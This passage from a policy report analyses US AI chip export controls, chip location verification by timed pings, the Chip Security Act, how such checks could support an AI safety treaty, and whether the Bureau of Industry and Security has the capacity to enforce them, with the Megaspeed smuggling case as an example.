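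Earlier controls give his warning some weight. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran American export controls, lists night-vision equipment and commercial satellites among the products for which strict controls encouraged foreign alternatives. He doesn't think the answer is simply to sell more, because large-scale exports will eventually reach China and Russia. He also doubts that companies can permanently fix their safeguards.

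Switching to a downloadable model would also carry a safety risk. A hospital in Lyon running its own copy of a Chinese model would not lose it because of a letter from Washington. But if the model turned out to be dangerous, neither its developer nor any government could withdraw it, and other users could remove its safeguards from their own copies.

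## Chip location verification, for catching smugglers and for checking a treaty

Lutnick could cut off Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on Anthropic's servers. BIS has much less control over a chip that has left the country. A licence names the buyer and the destination, but the buyer can later ship the chip elsewhere. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

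Location verification is any technical or physical check that a chip is where its exporter or owner says it is. Congress is close to requiring it for exported AI chips. A safety agreement would also depend on knowing where chips are, but its inspectors would have to account for chips that no American exporter handled. They would also have to find out what all the chips were being used for.

### Measuring distance by time

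The best-known technical method uses a "ping", a short message that asks for a reply:

1. The manufacturer stores a secret number, called a private key, inside each chip. It publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signature.
2. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have guessed in advance.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends back the result.
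4. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from that chip, and records how long the exchange took.
5. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The last step works because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so the distance can be at most half of what light could cover in the time:

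maximum distance in km = 150 × round-trip time in milliseconds

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 750 km away. It can't be on the Chinese mainland or the Chinese island of Hainan, whose southern tip is about 2,000 km from Singapore. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes Hainan, Guangzhou and Hong Kong. The reply has to arrive within about 13 milliseconds to rule out Hainan.

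A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is in China. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, cables rarely run straight, and processing on both machines adds delay. A chip that really is in Bangkok, 1,400 km from Singapore, would need at least 14 milliseconds to reply over fibre and would fail the 13-millisecond test. A server in Bangkok would solve the problem, because a chip in the same city could reply in a millisecond or two, and the Chinese border, about 800 km away, is too far for a reply that fast.

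The network therefore needs servers close to the data centres it checks, especially near China. Hanoi is about 140 km from the border, so a chip's reply to a server there would have to arrive in less than a millisecond to show that the chip is not in China.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which leaves room for only about 0.2 milliseconds of delay. That accuracy is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which data centre in Johor Bahru it is in, or whether it is in Johor Bahru or Singapore.

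### How a smuggler could defeat it

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light, so a chip can appear farther from the server than it is but not nearer. Suppose someone moves a chip from Singapore to Shenzhen and leaves an ordinary computer in its place. The computer can't sign the server's challenge, so it has to forward it to the chip in Shenzhen, 2,600 km away. That round trip takes at least 17 milliseconds, and the server would notice the delay.

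The trick works if the smuggler first extracts the chip's private key, because the computer in Singapore can then sign the challenge itself. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this the main security problem with the method. How much it matters depends on how much work it takes to extract the keys. If every chip has its own key and a technician needs a day to extract one, hiding 50,000 chips would occupy more than 200 technicians for a year. A software flaw that exposed the keys of a whole product line would let a smuggler hide the same number almost at once.

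A chip can also stop responding to location checks. It might have been smuggled, but it might equally be in a warehouse, under repair, or in a data centre that its owner keeps offline for security. Somebody would have to decide how long a chip may go without responding before sending an inspector.

In 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist who has designed chips, planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up, according to Reuters. A smuggler would then gain little by disconnecting a chip to avoid tracking. But whoever controlled the licences could also use them to switch off somebody else's data centre.

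Even a perfect location check doesn't show who is using the chips. If a Chinese company rents tracked chips in Malaysia, the chips stay where they are, so BIS has to find the company through the customer checks in the November 2026 rule.

### What already runs on real chips

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for mandatory location checks, says working prototypes run on Nvidia's H100. This shows that existing hardware can verify a chip's location. But a prototype run by people who aren't trying to defeat it can't show how well the method would withstand an attack by a smuggler with a good laboratory.

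Nvidia has the largest deployment of location verification. Its Fleet Intelligence software, introduced in 2025, monitors more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is less than 2% of the chips Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. The software estimates a chip's location from communication delays and from operating data sent by the servers, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026).

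On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia said it would require non-American "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to use the tool. The tool would let BIS audit their stock, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Nvidia didn't say when the requirement would begin or what would happen to a company that refused.

According to Voltgrid News, the tool relies on signed reports that Nvidia supports only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. This leaves out the older H100 and H200, which will remain useful for years. The H100 prototypes suggest that Nvidia could extend some form of checking to these chips, but owners who already have them have less reason to install it than buyers waiting for a delivery.

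Buyers waiting for chips may be willing to accept location checks. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers there now faced a new layer of compliance, and that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval. This is one seller's opinion, but it fits the idea behind conditional access, in which companies accept checks in return for chips.

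### The Chip Security Act

Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with Foster among its supporters. The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) made the same argument, that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and let more partner countries receive larger shipments.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable with techniques that are feasible when the Act becomes law.

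The committee's text lets the department choose among several kinds of mechanism, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, legal declarations by companies, and location pings. One is enough, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a blogger without legal training that quotes the bill at length. On that reading, the department could comply without putting a tracker in any chip. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) expected the cost to private companies to stay below the threshold at which federal law treats a mandate as a major burden.

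The committee also gave the department more time than the original bill had done:

| Duty | May 2025 version | March 2026 version | Latest date if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a basic mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Set up reporting of failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Finish assessing stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
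| Require stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The department could act before these deadlines. Rehman wants campaigners to press it to do so, and calls the first deadline the most important.

Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because a company that knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment out beforehand. This matters less for catching smugglers, because their chips are already missing and a warning helps only if they can bring them back for the audit. Surprise would matter much more under a safety treaty, where a company might want to hide extra chips or an illegal training run.

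If a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was still in a permitted place, and a reasonable time for repairs had passed, the company would have to tell BIS. The same duty would cover evidence that someone had disabled or fooled the mechanism. The Commerce Department could also keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that Congress should make this record compulsory because a later treaty could use it.

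### The defence bill in December 2026

The Act's supporters have tried to pass it by attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In June 2026 Huizenga offered a version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, that starts with an assessment of possible mechanisms and a report to Congress. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill.

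On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed attaching the Chip Security Act, the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act to the defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) describes the endorsement as the first sign of his support. House and Senate leaders had already agreed, and Faisal reported on 4 December that negotiators could release the text within days.

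The Act is therefore likely to become law soon, but Congress still has to vote, and the final wording could change the choice of mechanisms or the deadlines. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, described the Act's purpose by saying that any chip leaving the United States "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". A law that allowed declarations alone would not achieve that purpose.

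### The chip industry's objection

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Technology trade groups also wanted companies to validate the mechanisms worldwide before any mandate took effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replied that this was a trap, because nobody could test a system worldwide while the industry opposed deploying it.

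Foster says Nvidia took a different view in private. He says its engineers and representatives discussed the technical details with him and reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm this.

Foster supports the bill and is the only witness to those conversations, so his account would be weak evidence by itself. But Nvidia has since chosen to require its own tracking tool abroad, and in 2025 independent experts told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips. The claim that tracking is infeasible is therefore hard to defend for the newest Nvidia products. It may be more plausible for smaller chip companies that have no comparable software. The industry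 is also right that no one has yet run such a system across millions of chips whose owners want to defeat it.

### China's objections

Beijing objected well before the Act was close to passing. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "back doors" (hidden ways for an outsider to get into a device) in the H20 chip. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors or any remote means of controlling them.

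A year later, the Chinese government denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defence bill, calling American chip restrictions a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

A location check is much less intrusive than a back door. To answer a ping, a chip has to sign a random number, but it doesn't have to reveal any of its owner's data. Beijing still has some grounds for concern, because the manufacturer supplies and can update the software that answers pings, and a Chinese engineer can't easily confirm that the software does nothing else. Foster's proposal to stop unlicensed chips from starting up would have been the kind of remote control the regulator feared.

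Beijing also has an interest in making the accusation, because distrust of Nvidia pushes Chinese companies towards Huawei. It would probably object to anything that made smuggling harder, even if the technology were harmless. Offering Chinese engineers a chance to inspect the mechanism would show whether the objection came from real suspicion or self-interest, but lawmakers who only want to stop smuggling have no reason to make that offer.

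### What a treaty would have to check

Under an anti-smuggling rule, an exporter has to show that a chip is not in a forbidden country. Parties to a safety treaty would have to show one another that they had declared all their chips and weren't using them for a forbidden purpose. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied how the parties might show this if the main threat was a wealthy government determined to cheat.

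#### A complete inventory

One proposal for verifying a treaty is to track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. The parties would use declarations, inspections and factory monitoring to establish how many chips exist, and then keep track of each one. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. Remote checks would be less intrusive but would require chips that can protect their cryptographic keys from a state trying to extract them.

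The Chip Security Act would cover only part of such an inventory:

| Chips | Covered by the Act? | Needed for a treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| New Nvidia chips shipped to Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia chips already in a Malaysian data centre | Only if someone re-exports or transfers them | Yes |
| Nvidia chips in a Texas data centre | No | Yes |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips already in Shenzhen | No | Yes |
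| Huawei chips made and used in China | No | Yes |

By ChinaTalk's central estimates, smuggled and Chinese-made chips supply nearly half of China's compute. An American register of exports would omit the Chinese-made chips and list the smuggled ones at the wrong address, if at all. China would find a similar gap in the register's coverage of American compute, because the American companies that own most of the world's AI compute keep much of it in the United States.

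Small sites would matter too. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of about 5,000 chips could work together on one large training run even if they were far apart. A government that meant to cheat would probably spread its run out this way.

#### Evidence of what chips are doing

A chip that stays in its declared building can still train a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a record of all its work and shows that the unexplained time is too short for a violation.

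The difficulty depends on the treaty's threshold. A cluster of 50,000 H100s has 36 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. At 40% of peak speed, the cluster would need these amounts for a single training run:

| Size of run in operations | Chip-hours needed | Share of the month that the operator must account for |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 70 million | None, since the run can't finish in a month |
| 10²⁵ | 7 million | 81% |
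| 10²⁴ | 700,000 | 98% |

A treaty based on the draft agreement to prevent superintelligence would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, so it would leave an operator almost no room for unexplained work. Even the 10²⁶ row leaves less room than it appears to, because inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours at every site that might have joined the run, over more than one month.

Inspectors also need to know that the records are true. They could rerun samples of the declared work to see if the results match. The operator wouldn't want to hand over its code and data, so this would have to happen in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak secrets. Scher and Thiergart call such a facility "a tall order".

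They are more optimistic about limiting the connections between groups of chips, much as in the 256-processor product that BIS described in 2023. In their example, each group has 128 chips and only a slow link to the outside, which can carry the text of a chatbot's answers but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. Inspectors would need to examine and monitor the cables but wouldn't have to see any code. A group could still train a small model, so the limit has to match what the treaty forbids.

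Another proposal would put a secure processor beside each AI chip to compare what is in the chip's memory with the work the owner has declared. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips, but they thought most of the methods in their report were years from use.

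#### Checks that rivals trust

BIS only has to satisfy itself that a chip is not in China, but the results of a treaty check have to convince both sides, including when they clear a country suspected of cheating. If an American server reported that a Chinese cluster had stopped responding, China could say the United States had made up the result. China would also need its own evidence that chips the United States declared to be in Texas were actually there.

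The parties could run the servers jointly, or each could run its own in the other's territory. The method works the same whoever runs the servers, and a server needs little more than a good clock and a known address. The chips' keys are a harder problem. If Nvidia or an American agency kept copies, it could forge replies and make undeclared American chips appear to be idle in a warehouse. Chinese inspectors would want to see how the factory made and stored the keys, and American officials would have the same worry about Huawei.

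### What would carry over

| Part of the system | What the Act could provide | What a treaty would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | Signing keys in new exported chips | Keys in Chinese and American domestic chips, with proof that nobody has copies |
| Servers | A network near foreign data centres, if the department chooses pings | Servers in China and the United States under joint control |
| Registry | An optional record of exported chips and their users | A record of all chips that every party can check |
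| Tamper evidence | Reports to BIS when a check fails | Reports to all parties, and hardware that can resist a government laboratory |
| Workload checks | Nothing | Accounting, inspections or limits on connections |

The engineering developed to catch smugglers would carry over best to a treaty. Companies that had pinged millions of chips would know how often chips in their declared locations fail the check, how many servers are needed and which attacks work. Negotiators could then set reasonable limits on missed replies. Without that experience, inspectors might spend the treaty's first year investigating missed replies caused by slow networks.

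The Act's legal duties would be poorly suited to a treaty, because they apply to exports and require companies to report to a single government. Congress would have to pass a new law to cover a data centre in Texas. If it wanted to share the records with China or an international agency, it would also have to address companies' expectation that information about their customers and sites will stay confidential.

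### Whether the mandate would help a later treaty

Tracking chips could make a treaty easier to verify by reducing smuggling, which would leave inspectors fewer hidden chips to find. Scher and Thiergart also argue that export controls make verification easier by concentrating compute in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that have to take part.

Political support is another advantage. Few safety proposals could win a committee vote of 42 to 0. At the December hearing, Warren said she wanted to rein in unlimited AI development, but she presented keeping chips from China's military as a goal Americans shared whatever they thought of AI regulation (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Congress may therefore pay for tracking technology years before it would do so for a treaty.

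The same support could make the technology harder to share. *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (House Foreign Affairs Committee, 2026) quotes the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, saying the bill is "about winning the AI Arms Race". Another supporter praised it for denying computing power to America's adversaries. A Chinese official who first learned of location checks through this bill would have good reason to see a later request to put them in Chinese data centres as part of the same effort.

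Tracking smuggled chips could also make a future treaty harder to verify. Owners of those chips would have a strong motive to break the keys, and some would have help from the Chinese state. Their attacks might lead to more secure chips, but the other side would also learn how to defeat the treaty's checks. Tracking could also push more Chinese buyers towards domestic chips, which foreign inspectors know least about.

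This distrust could do serious damage if a treaty with China relied on remote checks built into American chips. A treaty that began with inspectors and cameras would depend much less on whether Beijing trusted Nvidia. China would have to let foreigners into its data centres, which is a large demand, but its own engineers could see everything the inspectors installed. China could also design its own location checks for Huawei's chips and let American engineers examine them.

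The Act would probably help a treaty more than it would hurt it, because Beijing already distrusts American chips and the experience of tracking them would be hard to get otherwise. Congress could make this more likely by making the chip records compulsory and ruling out remote shutdown. Nvidia already offers Fleet Intelligence as an open-source project, and the Commerce Department could require any mechanism it approves to be open source too, so that foreign engineers could at least read the code.

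The department's choice of mechanism matters even more. Audits would give it trained inspectors and tested procedures for counting chips, which a treaty could use immediately. They would also add nothing to the chip that Beijing might suspect, but they take far more people than pings do.

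## Whether the Bureau of Industry and Security could run a safety regime

The Chip Security Act would make BIS responsible for tracking large numbers of exported chips. A safety regime would also have to track chips that never leave the United States, and someone would have to judge whether the models trained on them were safe. BIS is a small agency that already has trouble keeping up with its work.

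### Budget, staff and workload

Torres (2026), in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, puts the agency's budget for fiscal year 2026 at $235 million. That was $68 million less than the request in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). For 2027 the administration wants to nearly double the budget, mostly to hire investigators. The agency's head, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, gave Congress the enforcement figures in July:

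| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

In June 2025 BIS had only 12 export control officers abroad, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025).

The full request is for 1,077 positions. *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists 425 new ones, so the agency probably has about 650 now. Around 350 of those are outside enforcement, covering tariff investigations, rules on foreign technology, and administration as well as licensing.

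The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *FY2025 BIS Annual Report*. Even if all 350 people had worked only on licences, each would have had a new application every two and a half working days.

In fiscal year 2023, BIS handled 37,943 applications in an average of 38 days and refused 2%, Marine Link reports. A July 2026 letter to BIS, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), blames the current leadership for the slowdown and notes that the Commerce Department has lost about 20% of its staff. But the average processing time had reached 60 days in 2024, so most of the increase came before the current administration.

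The official average may also understate the problem, because it covers only applications that BIS has processed. The letter cites reports that the agency was holding some routine applications indefinitely, although the law gives it 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President. In CSIS's survey of exporters, *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, 56% reported average waits of more than 180 days. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and those with a complaint were probably more likely to respond.

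GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024, while its funding roughly doubled. In that time the agency took on the chip controls and many other duties, but it never assessed how many and what kinds of staff it would need in the long run. The Commerce Department has accepted GAO's recommendation to make that assessment.

### What a safety regime would add

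By Epoch AI's figures, the world will have at least 43 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, counting all sales before this year and Nvidia's production during it. Five American companies own over 70% of global compute, or roughly 30 million. If their data centres hold 50,000 each on average, inspectors would have about 600 sites to visit. BIS expected its 2024 reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies, and each of them might produce six models a year that need testing. With 44 working weeks in a year, the staff needed would be roughly:

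| Task | Assumed volume per year | Assumed effort | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres | 600 sites, twice each | 4 people for 3 weeks | 330 |
| Testing models | 90 models | 10 people for 6 weeks | 120 |
| Reviewing notices and chip registrations | 5,000 filings | 1 person for 1 day | 25 |

That is 475 people before managers and lawyers, nearly three-quarters of the agency's current size. At the average cost per position in the 2027 request, they would cost about $200 million a year. A single cluster of 50,000 H100s costs more than seven times as much, so money is a smaller obstacle than it first appears.

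The threshold matters more than any other assumption. A threshold of 1,000 chips, as in the certification plan, could easily bring in enough small sites to lower the average to 5,000 chips per site. If it did, there would be 6,000 sites and the inspectorate would need about 3,300 people.

BIS would find it harder to hire the right people than to pay for them. It employs engineers who can classify a chip and agents who can trace a shipment through shell companies, but it leaves model testing to CAISI, in another part of the Commerce Department. Britain's AI Security Institute has similar expertise in testing models. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency has experience relevant to security audits because it already inspects thousands of contractors' sites that hold classified information. The Energy Department's laboratories have specialists in nuclear weapons and biology.

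BIS could draw on other departments for these skills, as it already does when it sends them licence applications to review. But GAO found weaknesses in that process and recommended that the Commerce Department give reviewing agencies access to all relevant information and consult them before changing a licence's conditions. Without such consultation in a safety regime, CAISI might agree to a model's release only on condition that the developer kept certain safeguards, and later learn that BIS had dropped the condition after the company contacted it.

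### Promoting exports and restricting them

The Commerce Department is supposed to help American companies sell abroad, through its International Trade Administration, and to stop some of those sales, through BIS. Both agencies answer to the Secretary of Commerce, as would a safety regulator in the department.

Nvidia's sales to China are the clearest test of whether the two duties conflict. After the government restricted the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for unsold stock and orders. When the administration reversed the restriction that August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China. In December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

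The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bars BIS from charging a fee to consider a licence application. In January 2026 the administration avoided both restrictions for Nvidia's H200 chips by imposing a 25% import tariff. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and the licence terms require the chips to be tested in the United States before they go to China, so Nvidia owes the tariff when they arrive for testing. BIS runs the investigations that provide the legal basis for such tariffs.

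If the 600,000 H200s that were in Hong Kong in November were worth $30,000 each, the 25% charge on them would come to $4.5 billion, 19 times BIS's 2026 budget. The money goes to the Treasury, so BIS itself has no direct incentive to approve sales.

The administration also defended these sales on security grounds, with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying in 2025 that selling China less advanced chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The decisions therefore don't prove that the department put revenue ahead of security, but the payments make its judgement hard to trust. If the chips would help China's military, a 25% charge doesn't make them less dangerous, and if they wouldn't, there is little security reason for the charge. Other governments would be equally suspicious of a safety regulator that took a share of a model's revenue when it approved the model's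 release.

The department has also been slow to promote exports that nobody considers dangerous. In July 2025 the President ordered it to create an AI exports programme, through which groups of companies would offer foreign buyers complete packages of chips, models and applications. The packages must still comply with export controls, so many large deals need a licence from BIS. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites industry data showing that licences to send chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and Britain took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. Soon after the administration took office, officials told licensing officers to stop processing licence applications for a time.

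So BIS doesn't always put promoting sales first. It kept Canadian customers waiting for routine approvals in the same year that the White House opened the Chinese market to the H20. The proposed 2027 budget would also nearly double BIS's funding while cutting trade promotion, especially commercial officers abroad (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Enforcement Gets Funding Boost in President's Proposed Budget*). On this evidence, the pressure to sell to China came mainly from the President and the Secretary, and separating BIS from the department's trade promoters would not have removed it.

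The November 2026 rule on rented compute also raises doubt about who makes export control policy. In announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had ordered and written it. Agencies often write rules together, but they rarely disclaim responsibility for one in a press release. The same announcement commits the United States to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology.

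If the statement is accurate, the White House had the Treasury write one of the most important chip rules in years, even though BIS has to interpret and enforce it. That shows the government can find the necessary expertise outside BIS. It would also worry a foreign government negotiating a safety agreement, because it would need to know whether a promise from BIS bound the rest of the administration.

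### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore that BIS investigators suspected of smuggling Nvidia's AI chips into China. The government has confirmed parts of the story, while others rest on unnamed sources in a New York Times report of 9 November 2026:

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity | Official statement |
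| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed | Official statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspect the company and interview its chief executive | Official statement |
| August 2025 | Nvidia's general counsel emails the investigators about the case | Unnamed sources |
| Later in 2025 | The Justice Department asks the Commerce Department to pause its work | Unnamed sources |
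| After the June inspection | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation | Official statement |
| November 2026 | BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List | Published rule |

The Department of Justice (2026) released the official account on 17 November in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. The statement doesn't mention the email.

According to the Times, Nvidia's lawyer wrote that Kessler had given the company permission to contact the investigators. Agents sometimes talk to companies about cases that involve them, but these agents were alarmed that Nvidia had invoked their superior. Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), which quotes the newspaper at length, adds that some officials thought the contact could taint the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler. *Commerce halted its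 Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a Commerce official who spoke to the Times, Kessler told them to keep handling the case strictly by the book. A department spokesperson has since said that the department acted "strictly by the book".

The report's sources said officials moved the case to the Justice Department to protect it from any appearance of influence, and the criminal investigation continued. That account is milder than the headlines, which said Nvidia's intervention halted the inquiry. Nobody has publicly established what Kessler discussed with Nvidia. Megaspeed faces no public charges and says verifiable evidence doesn't support the reports about its business.

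The delay in blacklisting Megaspeed is better documented. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department, the State Department, the Pentagon and the US Trade Representative had wanted the company on the Entity List for months, but "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026). Under BIS rules, an interagency committee can add a company by majority vote, but the Commerce Department chairs the committee and publishes the result. President Trump said Lutnick "might have delayed it", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

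BIS added Megaspeed and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November, about 17 months after its agents had inspected Megaspeed. In the rule, BIS cited a "significant risk" that the firms were or would become involved in diverting chips, but didn't say that any diversion took place (Bot Mutiny (2026), in *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*). One of the seven, Apex, is a subsidiary of Alibaba, which plans to fight the listing and says Apex never diverted restricted chips (Stanciuc (2026), in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties*).

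The criminal investigation was a weak reason to delay listing Megaspeed publicly. Such a delay can be justified because a listing may alert a suspect, but Megaspeed had known of the inquiry since the June 2025 inspection. The delay probably did limited harm, because Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company. But the same department restricted Anthropic's models within hours, so its leaders seem to have wide freedom to decide which cases are urgent. A safety regime would need fixed deadlines, especially in cases involving companies with good access to those leaders.

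Singapore's government asked Washington for help with its own inquiry in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance". A safety regime would depend on inspectors in different countries sharing evidence quickly.

#### The scale of other cases

According to the Department of Justice, prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling chips worth billions of dollars in total. Three of them are accused of diverting servers through South-East Asia in a scheme worth several billion dollars. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, if about right, amounts to roughly 1,500 for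 every enforcement position at BIS. Kessler told Congress that his agents had more cases and leads than they could handle and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger".

BIS has had more success with established companies. Its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Within about a year it announced settlements or penalties of $252 million for the American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials, $95 million for the software company Cadence and $36 million for Bosch. These cases are some of the best evidence that BIS could enforce rules against large AI developers, which are more like these companies than like smugglers because they have known addresses, assets and lawyers.

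### More money and paid informants

More money is the simplest remedy, and both the administration and AI safety groups support it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Congress to approve the full increase. Lutnick told Congress in April 2026 that new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call, *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS*, 2026). The Applied Materials settlement gives his claim some support, since it alone exceeded the agency's 2026 budget. But a few large cases can't guarantee a steady income, and in a well-run safety regime most companies would comply and pay no fines.

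The requested money would mostly expand what BIS already does. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* observes that almost all of it would go to enforcement and very little to licensing. The request includes 290 new agents in the United States but no new posts for testing models. It includes only 38 engineers and technical experts, who would mainly support enforcement cases.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay people to report smuggling. The Senate passed it unanimously in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Someone whose original information led to a fine would receive 10% to 30% of the money collected, or $9.5 million to $28.5 million for a fine the size of Cadence's. The bill would also protect informants from retaliation and keep their identities confidential. BIS would have to open a formal investigation of every credible report within 60 days and update the informant every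 30 days.

These rewards would suit a safety regime, because an engineer at an AI company is far more likely than a visiting inspector to know about an undeclared training run. But the bill covers only violations of export law, and Congress would have to extend it to safety duties. It also provides no new funds, so overworked agents would have more leads to handle, each with a deadline. The programme relies on fines for its money, and a smuggler's shell company may be unable to pay one, which would leave the informant with nothing.

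### Another department or a separate regulator

Congress could move licensing to a department with no duty to promote exports. The State Department already licenses weapons exports, and the Treasury enforces financial sanctions. Bessent's remarks suggest that either might have listed Megaspeed sooner. But the President approved the H200 sales, and any department under his control would have had to carry out that decision. The move could take years and interrupt the processing of thousands of applications, which exporters already find slow. In 2010, the Obama administration proposed merging the government's export licensing offices into one agency, but Congress never did so.

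A separate safety regulator has a better precedent. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that promotion weakened regulation, and in 1974 Congress split the agency, giving safety to an independent Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The AI bills now before Congress would put their new regulators inside the Commerce Department. This would separate safety from export licensing, but the regulators would still be under a Secretary who also promotes exports. Independence has limits too, as President Trump showed when he dismissed a member of the nuclear commission in June 2025.

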